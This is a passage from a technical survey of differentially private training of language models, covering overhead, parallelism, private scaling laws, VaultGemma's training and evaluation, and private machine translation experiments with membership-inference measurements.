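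The measured slowdown from private training depends heavily on the baseline. McKenna and colleagues report that on a transformer with about 10 million parameters, Opacus ran at 41% of the speed of plain JAX, and JAX-Privacy ran at 75%. Opacus is built on PyTorch, which ran at 64% of the speed of plain JAX without private training. Relative to plain PyTorch, Opacus therefore ran at 64% speed. Most of the apparent difference in overhead between the two private libraries comes from the speed difference between JAX and PyTorch.

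Batch size can affect speed as much as the choice of method does. In the FlashDP tests on GPT-2 small, ghost clipping ran at 20% of normal speed with one example at a time and 51% with eight. Saving memory helps mainly by making room for larger batches, and comparisons at equal batch size leave this benefit out. In Li and colleagues' tests on a 24 GB GPU, ghost clipping could train GPT-2 large, but Opacus and a simple JAX program could not, even with one example at a time.

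The extra memory and time also depend on how much of the model is trained. PyTorch's developers fine-tuned about 7.6 million parameters of BERT on an older GPU, a 16 GB P100. With a batch of 32 examples, ordinary training used 236 MB, ghost clipping used 362 MB, and storing each example's gradient used 1,142 MB. With 1,024 examples, ordinary training and ghost clipping both used 12.7 GB, and storing each example's gradient needed more memory than the GPU had. Step times at that batch size were close, at 5 seconds for ghost clipping and 4.2 for ordinary training, because most of the time went on the forward pass through frozen layers.

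Some reported savings cover only part of a training step. For Llama's largest layer, Ullah and colleagues report 99% less memory for calculating gradient lengths. The saving falls to 39% when the total includes the layer's stored inputs and output gradients. Only the 39% figure helps an engineer judge whether the layer will fit on a GPU.

### What changes when a model is split over many devices

In data-parallel training, every device has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Each device can therefore measure and clip the gradients of its own examples, and needs to share only the sum of the clipped gradients with the other devices. VaultGemma was trained this way on 2,048 chips. Models too large to fit on one device can't be.

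Fully sharded training stores only a share of the parameters on each device, and the devices temporarily collect one layer's parameters at a time. Each example is still processed on a single device, so that device can compute the length of the example's whole gradient. Ghost clipping adds communication because the devices have to collect every layer again for the second backward pass. PyTorch's version also combines gradients across devices after both passes, although only the second result is needed.

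Sharding is often worthwhile despite this drawback. In PyTorch's tests on eight A100s with 80 GB each, training almost all the parameters of Llama 3 8B with a full copy of the model on each device ran out of memory, even with one example per device. With sharding, each device could handle eight examples, and training processed about 6,400 tokens per second. When the program trained only adapters, full copies fit in memory, and sharding was slower.

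Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different devices, so no device holds an example's whole gradient. For standard clipping, the devices must exchange gradient lengths before any of them can clip. As He and colleagues explain, each device then has to wait, move its unclipped gradients to slower memory, or compute them again later. They avoided this by giving each device its own clipping norm, and used this method to privately fine-tune adapters on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The noise on each device depends only on its own clipping norm and the number of devices, so the devices don't need to exchange gradient lengths. Clipping on each device separately is a form of clipping by group, and it changes the direction of the gradient in the same way.

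Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several devices. Standard clipping is still possible if the devices add up their parts of each example's squared gradient length, but this requires more communication between them.

### What the libraries support

Opacus 1.6.0, released in May 2026, added fully sharded training, support for mixed and low precision, and a beta version of tensor parallelism for fast gradient clipping. According to PyTorch's documentation, sharded training doesn't support tied parameters, such as shared embeddings, so PyTorch froze the embedding layers in its Llama tests. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that efficient clipping methods usually assume that gradient lengths can be computed separately for each group of parameters, which shared embeddings don't allow.

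*Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 of Google's library in November 2025. The library handles batch sampling and padding, clipping, independent or correlated noise, accounting and auditing. Its clipping function also provides its sensitivity, which makes it harder to set the noise for the wrong clipping norm. Google has used the library to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. Engineers must still decide how to divide the model and data among the machines, and the library then divides the per-example gradients and noise to match.

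## How much data and computation does private pretraining need?

Private pretraining needs more computation than ordinary pretraining mainly because each step has to process more examples, although each step is also slower. VaultGemma processed about 26 times as many tokens in training as Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size. Its test scores are still closer to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, than to those of Gemma 3 1B.

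### Why private training uses huge batches

A larger batch lowers the noise-batch ratio but leaves the averaged gradient about as long as before, as the earlier worked example showed. The length of the noise across the whole model is approximately this ratio times the square root of the number of parameters.

With a clipping norm of 1, the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, and usually less because examples partly disagree. For a billion parameters and VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise compares with that signal as follows:

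| Batch size | Noise-batch ratio | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0006 | 19 |
| 32,768 | 0.000019 | 0.59 |
| 517,989 | 0.0000012 | 0.04 |

Ordinary training benefits much less from large batches than private training does. Up to a certain batch size, one ordinary step on a large batch improves the model about as much as many steps on small batches containing the same examples. Private training adds noise at each of those small steps.

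Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, compared training with and without differential privacy on a 30-million-parameter GPT model, using 600 million tokens of web text. Without privacy, the best batch size was 32 to 64 sequences. At ε = 8, it was 1,024 to 4,096, depending on the optimizer. The best private run reached a loss of 6.33 (a perplexity of about 560) with batches of 1,024, while the best non-private run at that batch size reached 4.10 (about 60). These results come from single runs of a very small model, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

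The number of tokens was fixed in that experiment, so larger batches meant fewer steps. With batches of 16,384, the model trained for only 36 steps. Training with both large batches and enough steps requires processing far more text, which accounts for most of the computation.

### Where larger batches stop helping

A larger batch includes each example more often, so the noise multiplier has to rise to keep ε the same. The Gaussian approximation used earlier for privacy accounting shows when this cancels the benefit. Solved for the noise-batch ratio, it becomes

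σ/B = 1 / (B · √ln(1 + (μN/(B√T))²)),

where B is the batch size, N the number of examples, T the number of steps and μ the privacy level. Suppose the example run, with its 1,000 steps and noise multiplier of 1, has a dataset of 100,000 examples. Keeping μ and the number of steps fixed gives:

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Noise-batch ratio | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0044 | |
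| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | −77% |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.00077 | −23% |
| 100,000 | 76 | 0.00076 | less than 1% |

The approximation understates the noise needed for the smallest batch, so the first improvement is somewhat larger than estimated. Increasing the batch size beyond 10,000 multiplies the computation and brings almost no further improvement. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, Anil, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) derived the same kind of turning point from the composition rules and found it again with a numerical accountant.

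The formula also explains why it works best to increase data and computation together. Doubling the dataset lowers the noise-batch ratio by only 11% with batches of 100, but by 49% with batches of 10,000. Raising the privacy budget has a similar effect, because μ and N appear in the formula only as a product.

VaultGemma's noise multiplier is below 1, so its batches were still well below the size at which further increases reduce noise less effectively. A larger batch would have reduced the noise almost in proportion to the increase in batch size, but it would have required more computation.

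### Private BERT in 2022

Anil and colleagues' model is now outdated, but it shows how much batch size can matter. They privately pretrained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that learns by predicting masked words, for 20,000 steps. With batches of 65,536, it predicted 33.2% of the masked words correctly at ε = 1.08 and 42.9% at ε = 10.6. With batches of about two million, accuracy reached 60.5% at ε = 5. Multiplying the batch size by 32 raised accuracy far more than multiplying ε by ten.

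Non-private BERT-Large reached 70% accuracy in 14,063 steps with batches of 32,768, or 461 million examples and 1.3 passes through the data. The private run processed 42 billion examples in 121 passes, about 91 times as many, and its accuracy was still almost ten points lower. The private run took 72 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

Besides large batches, Anil and colleagues needed unusually strong weight decay, which pulls the weights back toward zero at every step. BERT uses layer normalisation, which makes some layers' outputs independent of the overall size of their weights. Privacy noise gradually makes those weights larger, and the gradients shrink as the weights grow, so learning stalls without strong weight decay. They also tried starting with batches of 262,144 examples and increasing them to about a million, because gradients shrink during training while the noise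 does not. This reached the same accuracy with 14% fewer examples.

The stated ε of 5 may understate the privacy loss. The paper's algorithm draws batches of a fixed size, while its definition of neighbours adds or removes an example. As explained earlier, that combination needs twice the noise of Poisson sampling, so if the accountant assumed Poisson sampling, the true ε was higher. The stated ε also leaves out a search over 288 combinations of settings. The paper describes a way to make such a search private, which would raise ε to 10.

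### Predicting the loss before training

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, so engineers can choose a configuration without trying every option. The standard laws assume no privacy noise. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured scaling laws for private training. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise-batch ratios, and without noise for comparison.

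Every run used batches of 1,024 and lasted up to 128,000 steps. The researchers assumed that the loss depends on the batch size and ε almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. They could therefore add a chosen amount of noise directly and work out afterwards which batch sizes and privacy budgets it represented, without having to train with batches of a million.

For each model size and noise-batch ratio, they smoothed the recorded losses and fitted the curve

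L = E + A/T^α,

where L is the loss after T steps and E is the loss the curve approaches with unlimited training. The other two constants, A and α, describe how quickly the loss falls. The curve extends the predictions beyond 128,000 steps, and interpolation fills the gaps between the model sizes and noise levels they tried. Finding the best configuration then takes four steps:

1. Fix the dataset size, the privacy budget and the amount of computation.
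2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use exactly that much computation, counting six operations per parameter for every token processed.
3. Use a privacy accountant to find the noise-batch ratio for each combination.
4. Look up the predicted losses and choose the lowest.

The assumption about batch size is only approximately right. In one test of the smallest model, with the noise-batch ratio held fixed, batches of 128 gave an accuracy of 43.6%, while batches of 8,192 gave 36.7%. McKenna and colleagues looked for a bug, tried other learning rates and repeated the test in separate code, but could not explain the difference. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, which is some reason to trust the predictions for large batches.

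### What the scaling laws recommend

The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same computation. With 10²² operations, for example, the best model has about 100 million parameters under the scaling laws for private training and about 10 billion under those for ordinary training. A smaller model leaves more computation for large batches, and training adds noise to fewer coordinates. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio under the private scaling laws is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under a common rule for ordinary training.

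Using these configurations can save a lot of computation, but the amount depends on the alternative. McKenna and colleagues compared them with three fixed configurations for a dataset of 10 million examples. The best configuration needed a fifth of the computation to match the best of the three fixed ones. The saving was more than a hundredfold compared with the largest model, which followed the ordinary scaling laws. That model was a poor starting point, so someone who already knows to use large batches should expect a smaller saving.

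Extra computation also stops helping at some point, unless the dataset or the privacy budget grows too. These are some of the predicted limits, with δ fixed at 10⁻⁸:

| Examples | ε | Operations at which gains end | Best model size | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 |
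| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.23 |

Increasing the data tenfold lowers the loss about as much as raising ε from 4 to 64. This equivalence holds almost exactly for datasets from 100,000 to 100 million examples. If more data exists, collecting it is therefore a much better way to improve a private model than weakening its privacy guarantee.

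The model sizes in the last rows are less certain. No model was trained between about 330 million and 778 million parameters, so the repeated figure may partly reflect interpolation between a few sizes. The predictions also assume that no text is repeated. The experiments used slightly less than one pass through the data, but some of the recommended runs would use each example hundreds of times.

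Batch size can affect privacy even when ε and δ stay the same, because one (ε, δ) pair doesn't describe the whole privacy curve. McKenna and colleagues calculated an attacker's advantage in telling whether an example was in the training data for several configurations, all with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸. This advantage varied substantially with batch size, sometimes with almost no change in the predicted loss. Past a certain batch size, both the loss and the attacker's advantage increased. Engineers choosing between configurations with similar losses should therefore also compare their full privacy curves.

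### VaultGemma's training

McKenna and colleagues estimated that the best way to train a billion-parameter model privately would use data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Google then trained VaultGemma with about 12.7 billion sequences, an ε of 2 and, by the usual formula, about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Having more than ten times as many privacy units helped make the smaller ε feasible, though each unit was a sequence of text rather than a person.

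Google refined the scaling laws for this run using the extra tuning runs described earlier, and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computation for larger batches. Several configurations had similar predicted losses, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction for the one Google chose. This is good evidence that the method works for a larger model of a different type from the BERT models used to derive the original laws.

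Over 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens from a set of 13 trillion. Each sequence therefore took part about four times on average. For comparison, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the training details of the non-private model:

| | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 53 trillion | 2 trillion |
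| Tokens per parameter | 53,000 | 2,000 |
| Estimated operations | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Chips | 2,048 TPUv6e | 512 TPUv5e |

The operation counts leave out the extra work of clipping and the larger "teacher" model that helped train Gemma 3 1B through distillation. In distillation, the smaller model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the actual next token alone.

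Even Gemma 3 1B used a hundred times as many tokens per parameter as it would have under the rule of 20. Companies often train small models for much longer than the rule calls for, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The 26-fold difference in tokens is therefore a difference between two real training runs, and it doesn't measure how much extra text privacy requires for equal quality, which VaultGemma didn't reach.

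### How good is the result?

The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on seven standard tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
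| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Some of these scores are close to what a program could get without reading the questions. VaultGemma scored 26.5% on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing gets about 25%. On BoolQ, about 62% of the answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would match both VaultGemma and GPT-2.

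Gemma 3 1B did better on every test, with by far the largest relative difference on TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts. Differential privacy should hurt most on that kind of test. According to Google's announcement, VaultGemma learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. A non-private model can also learn from rare mentions. VaultGemma's answers contain more factual errors in other tests too, which a later section covers.

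The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 design and uses its data, while Gemma 3 1B has a newer design, uses different data and benefited from distillation. On the other hand, Gemma 3 1B used far less computation. A fair test would compare the same one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with and without privacy, but the report doesn't include one.

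### Is private pretraining five years behind?

Google concluded from these results that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. On the scores alone, this is a reasonable approximation. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and lost on the other three. GPT-2's average was about three points higher, mostly because of its ARC-Challenge score, which is suspiciously high because it exceeds even Gemma 3's. On the other five tests, VaultGemma averages 46.4% and GPT-2, which has 1.5 times as many parameters, averages 47.5%.

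The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 came out in November 2019, so the gap was closer to six years when Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. If VaultGemma is still the best privately pretrained model, the gap is now seven years.

The five-year figure also doesn't measure the difference in resources. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, while VaultGemma's dataset was more than a thousand times as large. A laboratory with the data and computers of 2019 could not have trained VaultGemma, so private training does not simply follow ordinary training with a five-year delay. The comparison also doesn't cover larger models. Non-private developers can improve a model by making it much bigger, but under the private scaling laws, a much bigger model is worth training only when the data and the batches grow as well.

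### Did VaultGemma memorise its training text?

VaultGemma showed no exact or approximate memorisation when it was given 50 tokens from each sample and continued the text. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if all of the next 50 tokens matched the original, and as approximately memorised if changing no more than 10% of it would make it match.

The test found no matches in a million random samples, so the true rate for this kind of prompt is probably below about three in a million. Privacy noise is the most likely reason for the low rate, but the test can't separate its effect from the effect of the model's lower quality, because a model that predicts text poorly will reproduce less of it. The Gemma Team found that the Gemma 3 models memorised much less than earlier ones, and the 1B version least of all. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so later improvements to the recipe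 can't explain its result, though its small size may have reduced memorisation.

In the 2022 BERT study, Anil and colleagues tested repeated text more directly. They added passages to the training data from one to ten times, and some more often, then asked the model to fill in a missing phrase. The private models memorised far less than the non-private one. They predicted phrases from passages repeated a few times about as well as phrases from passages they had never seen, but they memorised passages repeated many times. Changing ε from 1 to 10 made little difference. These results fit the privacy guarantee, which protects each copy but is weaker for a group of copies than for a single one.

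### What has followed VaultGemma?

No organisation appears to have released a larger or better privately pretrained language model since VaultGemma. The evidence is indirect, and a company could have trained one without announcing it. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's developers, still used it as the example of private training at production scale before discussing fine-tuning. Posts from December 2025 to October 2026 on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page include work on federated learning and private analytics, but no successor to VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), published in September, also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

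Recent research has instead used small models to look for ways to make private pretraining more efficient, such as better optimizers. Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across different directions, works very well in ordinary training. In Gaponov and colleagues' non-private language tests, it reached a loss 0.9 lower than plain gradient descent. In private training at ε = 8, the losses of the four optimizers they tried were within 0.25 of one another at their best batch sizes, and the older Adam optimizer did best overall. Choosing a suitable batch size mattered more than choosing an optimizer.

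Another approach reduces the cost of finding a good learning rate. Engineers can often tune a small model and transfer its settings to a larger one, but Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the usual rules for doing this fail with privacy noise. A layer's gradient tends to be concentrated in a few directions, while noise affects all of them. As the layer gets wider, the noise therefore grows relative to the gradient, roughly in proportion to

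(σ/B) · (√n_in + √n_out),

where n_in and n_out are the layer's input and output widths. Making both four times as large doubles the relative noise. No learning rate can correct this, because it scales the gradient and the noise equally.

Wang and colleagues instead match the relative noise in the two models. If the final model is four times as wide, they tune the small one with twice the noise-batch ratio, and adjust the clipping in layers whose widths don't all change together. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, the method transferred learning rates between models of different widths. It could greatly reduce the computation needed for tuning, but the final model would still need the large batches, because halving the noise-batch ratio means roughly doubling the batch size when the noise multiplier stays about the same.

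## What does privacy cost in machine translation?

Translation models are hard to train privately, partly because of the length of their output and the size of their vocabulary. A sentiment classifier predicts one label for a whole text, while a translation model predicts dozens of tokens in a row, and one error can cause others. Igamberdiev and colleagues ran their experiments on mT5-small, a multilingual model from 2020 with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Its matrices for input and output tokens hold about 256 million of its 300 million parameters. A sentence contains only a few dozen tokens, so its gradient affects only a few dozen rows of the input matrix, but private training adds noise to all 250,000.

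The text that most needs protection tends to come in small collections, such as one company's support chats. People also routinely paste private text into online translators, whose operators may keep it to develop their systems. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage*, cite the Norwegian oil company Statoil, where the use of online translation tools leaked a large amount of private information. Differentially private training would help only with text that an operator later trains on, and the operator would still see everything users submit.

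### How BLEU scores a translation

Most translation research reports BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. For each length n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as it occurs there. Then

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4).

BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise, it equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the translation and r is the number in the reference.

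Suppose the reference is "the meeting will start at nine tomorrow morning" and a model writes "begin" instead of "start". Seven of the eight single words match, as do five of the seven pairs, three of the six triples and one of the five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/16, and its fourth root is 1/2, so the BLEU score is 50. If the model keeps "start" but writes "ten" instead of "nine", two four-word sequences match and the score is 59. The translation with the wrong time scores higher than the one with a harmless synonym. Researchers make such misrankings less common by pooling the counts over a whole test set, but BLEU still measures wording rather than meaning.

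BERTScore, a common alternative, compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words, so synonyms get credit. Its raw scores are hard to interpret because, as Vu and colleagues note, they usually fall between 0.85 and 0.95 with a standard setup.

### The DP-NMT experiments

Igamberdiev and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small on three public datasets, two of which stand in for private text:

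- WMT-16, a standard German–English collection with about 4.6 million sentence pairs;
- BSD, about 22,000 pairs from fictional business conversations in Japanese and English;
- ClinSPEn-CC, about 1,000 pairs from Spanish and English reports of COVID-19 cases.

They trained with shuffling and with Poisson sampling at three values of ε, with δ fixed at 10⁻⁸. The table gives average BLEU scores over three runs for WMT-16 and five for the others:

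| Dataset | Batches | No privacy | ε = 1000 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-16 | Shuffled | 36.19 | 20.86 | 19.24 | 19.83 |
| | Poisson | | 15.12 | 7.23 | 2.35 |
| BSD | Shuffled | 10.09 | 1.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| | Poisson | | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ClinSPEn-CC | Shuffled | 5.42 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| | Poisson | | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Models trained on the small datasets translated poorly even without privacy, and essentially failed to translate when trained privately. The private ClinSPEn-CC scores are too low to rank meaningfully. For example, the model trained with shuffling scored higher at ε = 5 than at ε = 1000, which can only be due to chance or a difference in tuning.

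The size of the noise helps explain this. The researchers trained for at most 25 epochs, with batch sizes of 1,048,576 for WMT-16, 2,048 for BSD and 256 for ClinSPEn-CC. With those batch sizes, 25 epochs and ε = 1, the Gaussian approximation gives noise in one update that is about 0.2 times as long as the clipping norm for WMT-16, 70 times for BSD and 900 times for ClinSPEn-CC. The averaged gradient can't be longer than the clipping norm. As before, comparing lengths overstates the damage, but no batch size would make up for having a thousand sentences instead of several million.

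On WMT-16, most of the drop in score with shuffling had occurred by ε = 1000, where there is very little noise. Clipping is one possible cause. Another is the small number of updates, at most about 125 over 25 epochs with batches of a million. In the code that Igamberdiev and colleagues published, the example command for non-private training uses batches of 16, which gives about 284,000 updates in a single epoch. If they trained the published non-private model in a similar way, the drop from 36 to 21 is largely due to training with a few very large batches.

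The losses look smaller in BERTScore than in BLEU. On WMT-16, BERTScore fell from 0.95 without privacy to 0.92 with shuffling at ε = 1, and to 0.84 with Poisson sampling. But 0.84 is at the bottom of the usual range, and a model with a BLEU score of 2.35 does not produce useful translations.

### Why did Poisson sampling score so much lower?

At ε = 1 on WMT-16, shuffling scored 17.5 points higher than Poisson sampling. Shuffling gives a weaker privacy guarantee than the accountant reports, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the gap to correct sampling.

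Igamberdiev and colleagues suggest that Poisson sampling may draw some sentences much more often than others, so that the model misses useful examples at various stages of training. With batches this large, the effect should be slight. Each sentence has a 23% chance of entering any batch, so it appears in about 29 of the 125 batches on average, and 95% of sentences appear in roughly 19 to 38. Sampling would also be equally uneven at every ε, yet the gap grows from 5.7 points at ε = 1000 to 12.0 at ε = 5 and 17.5 at ε = 1.

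Earlier experiments on images found no such gap. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, took the image classifiers that had scored best with shuffling at ε = 3 and retrained them with Poisson sampling, changing nothing else. Across three datasets and two types of model, average accuracy never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. Chua and colleagues' later tests on advertising data, described above, also found little difference at equal noise. Translation could be different, but nobody has proposed a reason why.

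The researchers' other suggestion, that Poisson sampling needed more tuning, is more plausible. A learning rate that is slightly too high does more harm when there is more noise, which would fit the growing gap. If so, the experiment measured the effect of the settings rather than the sampling method.

There is good evidence that the settings did differ. Igamberdiev and colleagues give one batch size per dataset but no noise multipliers, and say only that training lasted up to 25 epochs. At ε = 1, an epoch on WMT-16 took 1 hour 30 minutes with shuffling and 4 hours 9 minutes with Poisson sampling. Non-private training took 2 hours 45 minutes, longer than private training with shuffling, although clipping doesn't make training faster. Igamberdiev and colleagues attribute some of these differences to sequence length, which they tuned separately for each configuration. The number of GPUs may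 also have varied, since they used "up to two".

The published example commands raise a similar question about batch size. Both use seven epochs and a noise multiplier of 13.18. The Poisson command sets a batch size of 524,288. The shuffling command uses that batch size on each GPU, and the accompanying example for calculating ε assumes two GPUs, for a total of 1,048,576. Run this way, the commands would give the shuffled model half the noise-batch ratio and half as many updates as the Poisson model. The published runs may have used other values, though.

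A factor of two in the noise could not explain the results anyway. Poisson sampling at ε = 1000 scored 15.12, lower than shuffling at ε = 1. If the batch sizes and numbers of steps were equal, the Poisson model had more than twenty times less noise and still did worse. Something other than the privacy budget must have lowered its score, such as the learning rate, the sequence length or a mistake in one version of the code. The shuffled results are also odd because they barely change between ε = 1000 and ε = 1. This could happen if the noise was small compared with the gradients, but a program that added too little noise would produce the same pattern.

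Vu and colleagues, who had all worked on DP-NMT, built on the same code and did their private training on a single GPU because sampling across several GPUs put duplicate examples into a batch. If any of the earlier Poisson runs used two GPUs and had this problem, one sentence could have moved the gradient sum by twice the clipping norm. That would weaken the privacy guarantee, though it wouldn't obviously lower the BLEU score.

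So the BLEU score of 2.35 is not a reliable estimate of what private translation can achieve at ε = 1, and the model that scored 19.83 doesn't have the stated privacy guarantee. The gap in the guarantee is fairly small, because each batch contained almost a quarter of the dataset and random sampling could therefore add little privacy. If the noise was correct for ε = 1 with Poisson sampling, the fixed-order calculation gives the shuffled model a valid ε of about 2. A BLEU score near 20 at ε = 2 would be a respectable result for such a small model, but someone would have to confirm the noise first. One pair of runs with the same noise multiplier, batch size, sequence length, learning rate and number of steps would settle the question.

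### Building a batch of a million sentences

Memory was the main obstacle for Igamberdiev and colleagues. At four bytes per number, the gradient for a single example takes 1.2 GB for mT5-small. They processed 16 examples at a time on GPUs with 80 GB, so a logical batch of 1,048,576 examples required 65,536 physical batches. Training for 25 epochs with Poisson sampling at ε = 1 would take more than four days.

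An attempt to save memory by freezing part of the model failed because Flax, the JAX-based library it used, applied the freezing only when updating the parameters. By then the program had already computed every example's gradient for the frozen layers. A program avoids this if it separates the trainable parameters from the frozen ones and has JAX compute gradients only for the trainable ones.

Earlier JAX programs for private training had mostly shuffled their data, so the team used the Poisson data loader from Opacus. Their program draws the whole logical batch first, splits it into pieces that fit on the GPU, and accumulates the clipped gradients. Nothing may rescale those gradients before the program adds the noise, because rescaling would change the sensitivity.

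Standard tools for accumulating gradients can break this procedure. Optax, a JAX library of optimizers, has generic accumulation tools that don't work correctly with its DP-SGD component, according to its documentation. An accumulator placed before the component would average gradients from different examples before clipping them. One placed after it would collect fresh noise from every physical batch, and with 65,536 batches the total noise would be 256 times too large.

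Researchers starting today would have less to build, because JAX-Privacy already combines these parts. McKenna and colleagues report that the library also handles empty batches and undefined gradients without breaking the privacy guarantee.

### Protecting whole conversations

Vu and colleagues asked what happens when the unit of privacy is a whole conversation instead of a sentence. They used mLongT5, a relative of mT5 designed for long texts, with Poisson sampling and three datasets:

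| Dataset | Content | Sentences | Documents | Values of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | German–English customer support | 13,380 | 355 | 1, 10, 99, 990 |
| BSD | Japanese–English business dialogues | 20,000 | 670 | 1, 10, 40, 400 |
| Europarl | German–English parliamentary speeches | 1,454,229 | 143,706 | 1, 10, 313, 3,130 |

The larger budgets are 1 and 10 multiplied by the number of utterances in each dataset's longest document. MAIA consists of real conversations. Its publisher had removed personal details, and the researchers filled the gaps with invented names and companies.

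Sentence-level training worked surprisingly well on MAIA. At ε = 10 the model reached a BLEU score of about 35, even though the dataset was smaller than the one on which mT5-small had failed. But the model was larger than mT5-small, and support staff repeat many stock phrases. Every line also began with a label such as "Customer:", which is easy to translate and raises the score a little. Still, the result shows that Poisson sampling doesn't prevent a model from learning to translate. On Europarl, which has far more data, the sentence-level model kept much of the meaning even at ε = 1, although one sample translation got stuck on the phrase "the Member States of the Member States".

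Document-level training failed without additional measures. On Europarl, even at ε = 3,130, one output was little more than the speaker's name repeated hundreds of times. MAIA has only 355 documents, and the best batch size was 256, so each update used most of the dataset and random sampling provided little privacy protection.

The researchers therefore trained the document-level model on public text first, without privacy. They joined sentences from the WMT22 translation collection into about 850,000 documents for each language pair. This improved translation at every privacy level, but nearly all of the improvement came from the public training itself. On BSD, the public model translated single sentences better than a model trained without privacy on BSD documents alone. Private fine-tuning at ε = 1 did not measurably improve the public model, whose BERTScore, rescaled so that unrelated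 text scores about zero, was about 0.38 both before and after. The sentence-level model without public training scored zero.

Europarl is a poor test of this approach because it is part of the WMT data. A model that has already been trained on the "private" speeches in the public stage can translate them well without learning anything from the private stage.

BLEU also makes the document-level models look weaker than they are at translating single sentences. These models tend to produce a reasonable translation and then repeat it until they reach the length limit. Repeating a perfect translation five times cuts the unigram precision, p₁, to about a fifth. Vu and colleagues suggest that removing the repetitions would bring the publicly trained model close to the sentence-level one.

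### Did larger units reduce leakage?

Vu and colleagues compared leakage using a membership attack. The attacker has a sentence and its translation, and guesses that the model trained on them if the model's loss on the pair is below a threshold. The threshold was the average training loss of the non-private sentence-level model. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing gives zero.

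Without privacy, the attack's advantage on MAIA was about half as large against the document-level models as against the sentence-level model. On BSD, its advantage was only 0.03 lower against the publicly pretrained document-level model than against the sentence-level model. Private training removed most of the leakage. On BSD, the pretrained model still leaked a little at ε = 400 but almost nothing at ε = 10. On Europarl, the attack had only a small advantage against the non-private sentence-level model and none against any private one.

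The researchers then counted personal details, such as names and web addresses, in the training sentences that the attack had correctly identified. On MAIA, these sentences contained about 80% of the details for the sentence-level model trained without privacy and 40% for the one trained at ε = 10. For the document-level models, the share was below 25% without private training and zero with it.

This result is much weaker evidence for document-level training than it appears, because the measure ignores false alarms. An attacker who flagged every sentence would "expose" 100% of the details without learning anything, and one who flagged a random 40% would expose about 40%. The zero for the document-level models is also unreliable. A model that translates single sentences badly has a high loss on all of them, so few or none fall below a threshold taken from a much better model. The attack also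 tested the document-level models on single sentences, although they had trained on whole conversations.

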